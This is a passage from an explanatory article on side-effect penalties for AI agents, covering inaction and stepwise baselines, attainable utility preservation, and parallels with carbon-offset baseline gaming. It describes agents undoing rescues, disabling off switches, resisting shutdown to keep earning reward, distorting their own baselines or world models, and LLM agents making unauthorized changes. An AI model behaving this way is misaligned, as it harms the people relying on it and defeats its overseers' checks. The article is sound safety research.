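She therefore wants the designer to make the distinction in the task reward. The designer could give the agent 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 points at the moment of rescue. In the example above, the agent would gain 1 point a step by keeping the vase safe and lose only 0.4 to the penalty, so it would no longer gain by breaking it. The agent would earn no such reward for leaving the door open, so it would still close it.

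Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, doing nothing would mean leaving the vase safely off the belt. This works only if the agent gets rewards for completing parts of the task, and not for intermediate steps meant to guide its learning. For instance, a reward for opening the door would make the open door part of the new baseline.

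Both solutions seem sound for the vase, but they require the designer to know which effects should last. Suppose an agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died. If it is rewarded only once, for the cure, the inaction baseline gives it a reason to let the patient die afterwards. To prevent this, the designer has to reward the patient's continued survival and every other lasting benefit of the task. That is still easier than listing everything the agent must not damage, because the designer knows what the task is for.

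Naiff and Goel think undoing an action is often harmless, or even useful, soon afterward, as when a robot closes a door it has just opened. Undoing becomes more dangerous later, because other people may have made decisions that depend on the change.

### Larger worlds and language models

The 2020 paper also tried a slightly larger problem based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent collects coins in a grid where boxes block the way, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they can't be recovered. With three boxes, an agent without a penalty trapped all three. Calculating exactly how easily the agent could reach each state took too much memory, so the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate it. With that estimate, the agent still trapped about one box per episode.

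The same approximation worked better against interference. In the sushi world, agents without a baseline interfered 0.64 times per episode on average, compared with 0.05 for those with the inaction baseline. But these experiments didn't test for undoing, the main known weakness of the recommended baseline. The vase stood in the agent's path instead of on a belt, so the agent never had a rescue to undo.

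Research on these two baselines seems to have largely stopped. The examples of side-effect penalties in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) all date from 2017 to 2020. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a language-model agent under a penalty that uses either the starting state or inaction from the start as its baseline.

Some recent work uses related penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes an agent's side effects but measures them against the stepwise baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the risk of harm relative to a reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest test with language models. Its agents write code and play text games, but it compares each action with a cautious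 alternative available at the same step.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating the agents' behaviour. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and any other change counted as damage. In one type of task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent failed if it also commented on the related internal ticket.

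The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Most of the problems came from ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked a question first but acted without doing so 38.8% of the time. When the request was clear and the model achieved the goal, it also made an unauthorized change in 4.1% of runs. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

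A list of permissions removes the need to predict what the ticket would have looked like if the agent had done nothing. But someone has to write the list for each task, and Krakovna and colleagues wanted a general penalty to avoid that kind of work.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) looked at tasks that only required finding information, so any change to the records was unrequested. One type of agent made such changes in 9 of 465 tasks and another in 2 of 466. The paper recommends that benchmarks also check the final state for unrequested changes. Such a check in effect uses the starting state as its baseline. It works in a simulated office where only the agent edits the records, but in a real office it would also flag every change colleagues made while the agent was working.

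## AI agents measured afresh at every step

If an agent's penalty compares the present with a world in which it never acted, an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt can gain by putting it back. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this motive. At each step, the baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, with the effects of its earlier actions left in place.

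Suppose again that the rescue earns 50 points and incurs a penalty of 4 because the vase would otherwise have travelled on and broken. One step later the vase is off the belt, and it would stay there if the agent did nothing. An agent that stays put receives no further penalty and finishes with 46 points. Putting the vase back would now depart from the baseline and add to the penalty. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline, none of the penalties they tried led the agent to undo the rescue in the rescued-vase world or to interfere with the dish in the sushi world.

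The stepwise baseline also takes people's reactions into account. If someone rearranges a room around a table the agent moved an hour ago, the new arrangement becomes part of the next baseline, and the agent has no reason to disturb it.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner and colleagues combined this baseline with a new deviation measure, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They assume that designers will often get the reward wrong and correct it later. A correction is useless if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment, so the robot should stay able to pursue the right goal, even before anyone has specified it. They hypothesize that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Broken equipment sets back almost any plan for the factory, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a set of arbitrary goals will probably preserve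 its ability to pursue the right one.

For each of these auxiliary goals, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for the null action,

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did before. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent waits, and an action would change these values to 10, 3 and 5. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, which is a fifth of the total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the action costs 0.13 points.

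Dividing by the total makes λ easier to interpret. In the original test worlds, completing the task usually earns 1 point and ends the episode. All the auxiliary values then fall to zero, so the fraction is exactly 1 and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

The penalty counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, even when the agent is becoming better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues included gains because a measure that counts only losses would let an agent disable its off switch without penalty. However, the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel point to an argument that an agent could get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent that it doesn't control.

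### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid: trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They generated 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points from a hidden performance score if it caused the side effect.

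They also changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulation of later steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
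| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures are informative because they occur where the theory predicts them. The agent undid the rescue with the inaction baseline and stopped the pallet with the starting-state baseline. The full method's perfect record is weaker evidence, because each world tests for a failure that researchers had already identified, and the agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the results don't show that auxiliary goals are a better measure.

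More surprisingly, five random goals were enough in the crate world, even though no random goal described a side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as support for the idea that abilities rise and fall together. It is some support, but these worlds have only dozens of states, and a stuck crate is likely to affect almost any goal in so small a space.

### Fragile patterns in SafeLife

A harder test used SafeLife, an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of possible states, and an agent can disrupt a living pattern just by walking up to it. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who created SafeLife, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

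In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave agents four tasks that involved creating or removing cells of certain colours. The side effect was damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. The researchers measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed naturally. The table compares agents trained with AUP to agents trained with the same learning algorithm (PPO) but no penalty.

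| Task | Reward under AUP | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, usually with little or no loss of reward, but the size of the reduction varied. When the researchers ran the first task again on other randomly generated levels, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. They also scored agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

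The same experiment included an agent penalized for every change from the starting state. In two of the three tasks without random growth, it did less damage than AUP but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. This is probably the best evidence from a larger world that a starting-state baseline fails when the world changes by itself.

AUP used a single auxiliary goal here, which a neural network produced by compressing the agent's view into one number. Four or eight goals worked less well, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. The penalty's weight, λ, was set to 0.1 by default. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. *RLVP* (2026) calls a similar collapse the "inaction trap". When its agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, they never completed a task. The paper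 recommends penalizing specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by doing nothing.

### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact both in the real world and in the baseline, so the penalty is small or zero. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent is not penalized for it.

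The repair is to simulate the future from both states before calculating the penalty. These simulations are called inaction rollouts, because the agent does nothing in either of them:

1. Start from the real state, with the vase on the belt. Two steps later it is broken.
2. Start from the baseline state, with the vase still off the belt. Two steps later it is intact.
3. Charge the agent for the difference now, when it puts the vase on the belt.

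Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at one later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and weight the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights add up to 1, and those from k steps ahead onwards add up to γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, the agent incurs 98% of the full penalty for a vase that breaks after two steps, but 37% for one that breaks after 100.

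Rollouts also explain the off-switch results. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is running, with γ at 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, that goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249 and the one-step penalty is only 1. In a rollout the agent keeps doing nothing and gets shut down, so the comparison captures nearly the whole difference between staying on and being shut down. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues went back to the one-step comparison, so those results don't test rollouts in a large world.

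Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, identify another weakness, which is that a rollout assumes the agent takes one action and then does nothing. A robot that jumps can't prepare its landing in the simulation, so an ordinary jump looks like a fall. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next. Naiff and Goel consider having the agent plan its actions for a fixed period and comparing the plan with doing nothing for that long. The robot could then land and undo its own temporary effects, but harm after the period would go unpenalized.

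### A penalty the agent can't win back

Even a perfect rollout leaves a problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent that opens the front door on its way to the store. The agent receives a penalty for opening the door because the rollout correctly predicts that the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. But the penalty stays the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, and once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the measure gives the agent no reason to close it.

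For example, suppose the trip is worth 50, a broken vase incurs a penalty of 10, and closing the door takes time worth 1.

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Stepwise, losses only | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 − 1 = 39 |
| Stepwise, losses and gains | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 − 10 − 1 = 29 |

The last row applies to AUP. Closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise break, which counts as a second change, so the agent is penalized twice even though it leaves the house exactly as it was.

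Krakovna's work on baselines describes a trade-off between updating the baseline at every step and fixing it at the start. An updated baseline includes the agent's past mistakes and achievements, so the agent has no reason to reverse either. A fixed baseline includes neither, so the agent has a reason to close a door it left open, but also to break a vase it rescued. Krakovna prefers the fixed baseline, combined with a reward for every step that the vase stays intact.

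Lindner and colleagues have three objections to that solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore other harm done by the finished task. Some tasks have no end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, an agent that earns 1 point a step for an intact vase would lose 10 points if it were switched off ten steps early.

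The third objection seems the most serious. A penalty that counts gains might help, since AUP with an inaction baseline left the off switch alone in the small worlds. But the agent had only 1 point at stake in those worlds. Lindner and colleagues would prefer a new baseline built on a map of causes. The agent would have to preserve whatever follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase's survival, but could undo everything else, such as the open door. That would separate the two cases correctly, provided somebody can draw the map and the task has a definite goal.

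### When doing nothing means a crash

All these baselines rely on a null action, and in some situations doing nothing is the worst thing an agent can do. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee too.

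If a measure counts gains, an agent can even reduce its penalty by doing damage. Suppose ten auxiliary goals are worth 1 each. In the baseline the car crashes, which makes all ten impossible, while a coffee stain makes only one impossible. An agent that steers safely without spilling its coffee differs from the baseline by 10. If it steers safely but spills the coffee, it differs by only 9, so its penalty is smaller.

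Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway and add that the older inaction baseline can also be unsafe, because the car is already moving if the agent takes over from a human driver. A better default, such as following the road, could help, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to define without reference to the task. A general penalty was supposed to make task-specific rules unnecessary.

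Another possible default is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always leaves the decision to a human. Kosoy uses this comparison to measure performance, not side effects, but it would give the car a sensible default whenever a competent driver is ready to take the wheel.

Recent work has mostly assumed a safe default or redefined it. Overman and Bayati adapt the AUP penalty to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models that act as overseers. They also adjust λ automatically:

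new λ = old λ + η · (harm − target)

With a step size η of 0.1 and a target of 10%, λ rises by 0.09 after a harmful action and falls by 0.01 after a harmless one, so it settles when about one action in ten is harmful. One test used a text adventure game that offers ethical and unethical choices. Avoidable violations made up 21.5% of the agent's actions without a penalty and 10.9% with the 10% target. The average game reward fell from 54 to 49, well within the variation between runs. In a second test, weaker models checked a stronger model's code. Harmful results stayed near the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

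Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, but the proof assumes that the baseline action is always harmless. The game has no option to do nothing, so their baseline was whichever available choice had the fewest violations, as counted by separate runs of the same model that was playing. On the winding road, their method would make things worse if the baseline were the null action, because each crash would raise λ and push the agent further towards doing nothing.

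Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a hypothetical null action that by definition leaves the world exactly as it is and that the agent can't choose. The baseline for the car is then the present moment, with the coffee still in the cup, so a spill would count as impact. But so would every change that happens by itself, including the movement of a sushi dish towards a diner, which could again give the agent a motive to interfere. Nayebi ranks low impact below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, which could limit the damage but wouldn't correct the baseline.

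*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) leaves the definition to a contract. An action has side effects if, compared with an agreed null action, it changes listed items such as financial records, databases or sent emails, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. That could work for refunds and database entries, where doing nothing has a fairly clear meaning, but it helps much less with a moving car.

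### Small actions in unstable systems

Lindner and colleagues also worry about systems in which tiny disturbances grow. If a robot crosses a room, the weather a month later may differ from what it would have been. A penalty based on the difference between the world with the action and the world without it would then be large for almost every action.

Suppose a safe route is worth 10, a destructive shortcut is worth 11, and both have the maximum deviation of 1. The agent does nothing if the penalty weight λ is above 11 and prefers the shortcut at any lower value, so no setting makes it take the safe route. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of the consequences of crossing the room. The problem matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such unstable effects, since the agent can do most of its work without them.

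Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because a change in the weather also alters coarse features. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty that did this.

The SafeLife results suggest the problem may be worse for some measures than for others. Small disturbances can spread in SafeLife too, yet AUP still earned more reward than the agent without a penalty in the task with random growth. AUP measures how well the agent can pursue a goal, which can stay the same even when the position of every cell changes. But these results come from one game with a very simple auxiliary goal, and they may not hold in real systems with unstable dynamics.

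### Rewarding the agent for possible future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues addresses side effects differently, by assuming that the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same surroundings. A broken vase matters because the next task might be to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns a bonus for every possible future task, equal to the task's probability multiplied by γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. A further factor, β, sets the weight of the bonus. The paper treats every state of the world as an equally likely goal.

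To avoid rewarding interference, they add a baseline policy, which is a default way of behaving, such as doing nothing from the start. They imagine a second agent that has followed this policy and now attempts the same future task. If it needs n′ steps, the bonus for that task depends on the slower of the two:

γ^max(n, n′)

Suppose the second agent needs five steps to complete the task and γ is 0.99. The real agent gets 0.95 if it needs five steps or fewer, so it gains nothing by making the task easier than it would have been by default. If its actions have made the task take eight steps, it gets 0.92. If the second agent can't complete the task at all, the real agent gets nothing for the task, even if it can complete it.

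In a world without chance events, the future-task version creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, but it offers a clearer reason for the penalty and a more practical way to set its weight, β. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task, which a designer can check without a hidden safety score. An exact version of the method caused no side effects or interference in four small worlds, while a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable failed whenever the task required something irreversible.

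The method leaves the choice of baseline policy to the designer, so it doesn't solve the winding-road problem. As *Be Considerate* (2021) notes, the bonus also depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. Damage that limits only other people might therefore not reduce the agent's bonus.

Chance events cause another difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere with the person, and it shouldn't break the vase itself if the person doesn't.

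Their proof that the method avoids interference doesn't cover this case, and their formula shows why. If a future task requires an intact vase, the agent gets the bonus only if the vase survives in both the real world and the imagined one. If the agent does nothing and chance operates separately in each world, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it blocks the person's way, the vase is certain to survive in the real world and the probability rises to 0.9. Ignoring the discount for time, the agent therefore expects a larger bonus if it interferes.

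The incentive disappears if the same chance events occur in both worlds. The person then knocks over the vase in both worlds or in neither, and the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes. A simulator can do this by using the same random numbers for both worlds, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

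## Which offset failures recur in AI side-effect penalties

No published work appears to compare carbon offsets with AI impact measures, so the parallels here are inferences from two separate literatures, except where a named source makes the point.

Each comparison depends on who could change the baseline and what they would gain. In an offset scheme, it is usually the project developer, who gains money. An AI agent could change the baseline through its actions or its predictions. The training process could favour agents that do this, even if no agent works out the benefit. The designer could also choose a baseline that makes the agent look harmless.

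### A baseline bleak enough to hide the damage

The strongest match is with forest projects that claimed credits by greatly overstating how much clearing would have happened without them. A side-effect penalty that counts only losses has the same weakness, because an agent's action seems less damaging if the world is assumed to be worse without it.

Suppose the world has ten possible states, each either reachable or not, and an action leaves six of them reachable. The relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues is then the share of the ten states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but now can't. If doing nothing would have kept all ten reachable, the penalty is 0.4. If doing nothing would have left only five of those six reachable, the penalty is zero, even though the action has the same result.

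A penalty of zero is right if the five-state baseline is accurate, because the agent has then left the world slightly better off than it would have been. If doing nothing would have kept all ten states, the zero penalty is wrong in the same way as over-crediting. The penalty is zero only if the baseline already counts every state the action destroyed as lost. If two of the baseline's five remaining states are among those destroyed, the penalty is 0.2.

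Some penalties count every difference from the baseline, including gains. The table shows what the same action would then cost.

| Reachable after doing nothing | Losses only | All differences |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same six | 0 | 0 |
| Five of the six | 0 | 0.1 |
| One of the six | 0 | 0.5 |

If the penalty counts only losses relative to the baseline, a bleaker baseline never hurts the agent, and the bleakest one also spares it any penalty for what else it breaks later. When the penalty counts gains as well, the agent does best with a baseline that exactly matches the result of its own action, and a baseline with one state left is worse for it than an honest baseline with ten. Counting gains therefore removes the motive to exaggerate without limit, but the agent would still benefit from a baseline that already included its own side effects.

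The preference reverses if the agent earns a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable, as Krakovna and colleagues later proposed. The bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability only while the baseline is fixed. In the ten-state example, the bonus counts the states reachable both after the action and after doing nothing. It is 0.6 with the ten-state baseline and 0.5 with the five-state one, so an agent that could change the baseline would want one with more reachable states.

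An overly optimistic baseline causes a different harm. If it wrongly shows the sushi dish surviving, the agent again gains by keeping the dish from the diner.

A baseline can be too pessimistic even when nobody manipulates it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warned that an inaction baseline is a problem when doing nothing ends badly. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, but without the agent, a person would probably have been driving. California's forest rules allowed a similar error by letting owners model heavy logging that they had never planned.

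### Inflating the reference period

Refrigerant plants could raise their ceilings by producing or wasting more in the years from which regulators took the data. An agent can't manipulate a starting-state baseline this way, because the designer fixes it before the agent acts. Nor can the agent manipulate an inaction baseline this way, because that baseline depends only on the starting state and on what would happen if the agent did nothing.

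Both can miss earlier damage if the agent works in the same place day after day. If each day's baseline starts from that morning's state, Monday's damage becomes part of Tuesday's baseline. Simple experiments avoid this by starting every episode from the same state.

The stepwise inaction baseline is more open to manipulation, because each new baseline starts from a state the agent's own actions helped produce. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses it so that no action incurs the same penalty repeatedly and doing nothing is never penalized. The drawback is that past damage becomes part of the baseline.

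| Baseline | Can the agent's actions move it? | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Only before the task begins | The starting point |
| Inaction | Only before the task begins | The starting point and the null action |
| Stepwise inaction | At every step | The null action and how far ahead to simulate |

Moving the baseline benefits the agent only if the penalty for moving it is smaller than the later penalty it avoids. Suppose a penalty counts only whether a vase is intact, and compares simulated futures with a discount factor of 0.99. Smashing the vase incurs a penalty of 1. Putting it on a conveyor belt that will break it in 100 steps incurs a penalty of 0.37. If the agent smashes the vase one step later, it incurs another 0.63 because the vase in the new baseline still has 99 steps before it breaks, and the total is again about 1. If the agent instead waits for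 the belt to break the vase, it incurs no further penalty.

The agent therefore gains by waiting, but it can't avoid the penalty entirely unless the harm comes after the simulation ends. Refrigerant operators were better off because they faced no penalty for extra waste in the reference years.

### Learners that changed their own data

No published experiment appears to show a trained agent shifting the baseline of its own impact penalty. The nearest evidence is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studies learning systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will receive later. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could do better by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

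In the simplest test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Suppose both normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes 1 from the next step's error, so a learner that keeps doing it has an expected error of about 1.25 per step. A plant operator who runs a dirtier process in the reference years would similarly be accepting a loss at first for a larger gain later.

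Ordinary training didn't lead learners to do this, because it adjusts their predictions using only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, called population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The later benefit affects which learners the outer loop copies, and learners trained this way often failed the test, although nobody had changed the definition of a good score. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop also changed users' interests earlier, faster and to a greater extent.

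These tests show that a training process can exploit an incentive that is invisible to the learner at each step. They don't show how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers built the opportunity into the tests. In agents with impact penalties, the same thing may happen without an outer loop. These agents usually learn from the sum of their future rewards, so training can favour an action that reduces reward now but lowers later penalties.

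### Choosing a favourable comparison

Developers of forest offset projects could choose reference areas that were easier to reach, and so easier to clear, than their project areas. The designer of a side-effect penalty similarly chooses what counts as doing nothing, which features of the world to compare, and which other goals the agent should stay able to pursue.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which aims to remove an agent's incentive to influence some "delicate" part of the world, gives three ways to set the baseline. The designer can work out what would happen under a default policy, forecast how the delicate part would naturally change, or use a fixed value such as its starting one. Suppose a user spends 20% of their reading time on politics when a recommender starts and 40% a year later. The measured change is 15 percentage points if a default policy would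 have led to 25%, 5 points if the designer forecasts a natural rise to 35%, and 20 points if the baseline is the starting value.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest using a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having no recommender, and they treat the resulting changes in users' preferences as natural. In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than one that optimized only for the next step, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

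They offer the random recommender as a cautious reference and expect it to flag some harmless changes. But this baseline doesn't remove the influence of earlier systems, because their method learns how preferences change from records of people who were already using a recommender. If that system had made them angrier, the baseline would start from their anger.

The choice of features matters as much as the choice of baseline. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. A process that releases two tonnes of poison would get a smaller penalty than one that releases ten tonnes of oxygen. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme argument, that an action which slightly unbalanced the Earth could shift the planets' orbits over a billion years, so killing everyone would be trivial by comparison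 if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Weights can have the same effect. The action that gets a penalty of 0.4 when all ten states count equally gets 0.05 if the four lost states carry only 5% of the total weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback, since people care about some states much more than others. That is sensible, but it gives whoever supplies the feedback or sets the weights a lot of control over the result.

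A designer would have a motive to choose a misleading baseline if somebody else, such as a customer or a regulator, treated low measured impact as evidence of safety. The designer would then be in the position of a forest developer, whose buyers rely on a number calculated from the developer's own choices. A designer who only wants a less restricted agent doesn't need a misleading baseline, because they can reduce the weight of the whole penalty. None of these papers reports a case of a designer manipulating a baseline in this way.

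A test environment can also make a baseline look better than it is. Turner and colleagues note that in the static tasks of SafeLife, the game-like environment described earlier, a penalty for any change from the starting state correlates strongly with their hidden measure of damage. The green cells in these tasks would have stayed as they were without the agent, so the penalty and the damage score use nearly the same baseline. Good results there are weak evidence of how the penalty would perform in a world that changes by itself.

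### Forecasts that the agent makes itself

Developers of early forest projects projected past deforestation rates into years when conditions had changed. An agent outside a simulator also has to forecast its baseline, and it could lower its penalty by distorting its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel think it would have even more reason to distort its model than to tamper with its reward signal, because believing that its impact is low would help it pursue goals in the real world.

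An agent with a distorted model would do its task badly, which should limit the distortion. But this limit is weakest for the forecast the baseline depends on, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. A busy agent rarely does nothing for long, so it seldom finds out whether that forecast was right. Forest developers also seldom find out whether they correctly predicted what would happen without their projects.

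Even unintentional errors can favour the agent. *Causal Carbon*, a statistical analysis of offset rules, shows that small measurement errors can distort the market when owners choose strategically whether to enroll. An agent's choice among actions can have a similar effect. Suppose two equally good shortcuts would each break a vase, and each vase has a 50% chance of surviving if the agent does nothing. The agent's model estimates the chances at 20% and 80%. These errors cancel on average, but the agent takes the shortcut with the lower estimate, so its expected penalty is 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5.

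Perhaps the most worrying parallel is that the more options an agent can search, the more likely it is to find one where the baseline is wrong in its favour. This can happen without tampering, and even if the model is unbiased.

An agent might also influence its baseline by choosing what to observe. In later work by Krakovna and colleagues, agents that learned their baseline from experience assumed no change in states where they had never tried doing nothing. These agents earned a bonus that an overly optimistic baseline could increase, so in principle they could gain by never waiting in places where things get worse. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the results were similar to those with an exact baseline. The agents began by acting at random, which made them try doing nothing in many places.

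Carroll and colleagues give some reason for optimism about learned forecasts. Their model predicted changes in simulated users' preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules. However, they assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, and the model must also predict how users will respond to recommenders unlike those in its training data. They hope that records from many different recommenders would help.

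### An average that fits neither case

California's regional averages combined wet forest with dry forest, so owners of ordinary wet forest could earn credits without changing anything. Chance events create a similar problem for an agent.

When a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, Krakovna and colleagues want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over all occasions. If a designer uses the average anyway, the vase counts as 0.9 intact in the baseline. An agent that does nothing then incurs a penalty of 0.9 whenever the visitor knocks the vase over. If the agent breaks the vase on an occasion when the visitor wouldn't have, its penalty is 0.9 instead of 1.

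The average is correct, as it was for the Southern Cascades, but the agent may know which case it is in. If it can see that the person is about to hit the vase, it lowers its penalty by 0.9 by blocking their way. The agent uses private knowledge to choose when to interfere, much as a forest owner uses it to choose which land to enroll, and neither has to change the baseline.

The trouble comes from comparing one actual outcome with an average. If the designer compared two sets of probabilities instead, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, an agent that does nothing would incur no penalty, however the visit ends. But this would lose some of the detail that Krakovna and colleagues want to keep, because the comparison would not show whether the agent broke a vase that would have survived on this occasion.

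### Effects outside the measurement

A forest project can push clearing onto other land, where the accounts may miss it. It can also affect prices and production elsewhere. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) models an economy with clean and dirty inputs and finds that a higher offset price raises clean energy production but lowers the output of final goods. One of its two carbon accounting methods covers emissions across the economy.

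Side-effect penalties also have limited boundaries, since relative reachability and attainable utility cover only the agent's own abilities. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the only key, its own options are unchanged, so the penalty may be zero even though nobody else can get in. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical" because they depend on whose abilities they count. They add that a powerful agent could do great damage and still keep its own goals attainable, since it has many other ways to reach them. It might also act through other systems.

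These cases resemble leakage more than baseline manipulation, because the agent can gain by doing unmeasured harm even when the baseline is accurate. A penalty based on features of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, would cover other people's access to the storeroom if the designer had thought to include it.

Agents have fewer opportunities than forest developers to distort the baseline. When clearing moves from a forest project to the comparison land, it raises the baseline and earns the developer extra credits. An agent can't disturb its comparison world if that world exists only in a simulation, unless the designer also uses a real control group. For instance, if people in the control group received random recommendations but talked every day to friends who used the real recommender, their preferences would shift too, and the recommender's influence would look smaller than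 it was.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An offset developer can always earn more from a higher baseline, but an agent with a side-effect penalty can at best reduce the penalty to zero. The agent therefore has no reason to exaggerate the baseline more than it needs to hide its own damage, or to start harmful activities to be rewarded for stopping them.

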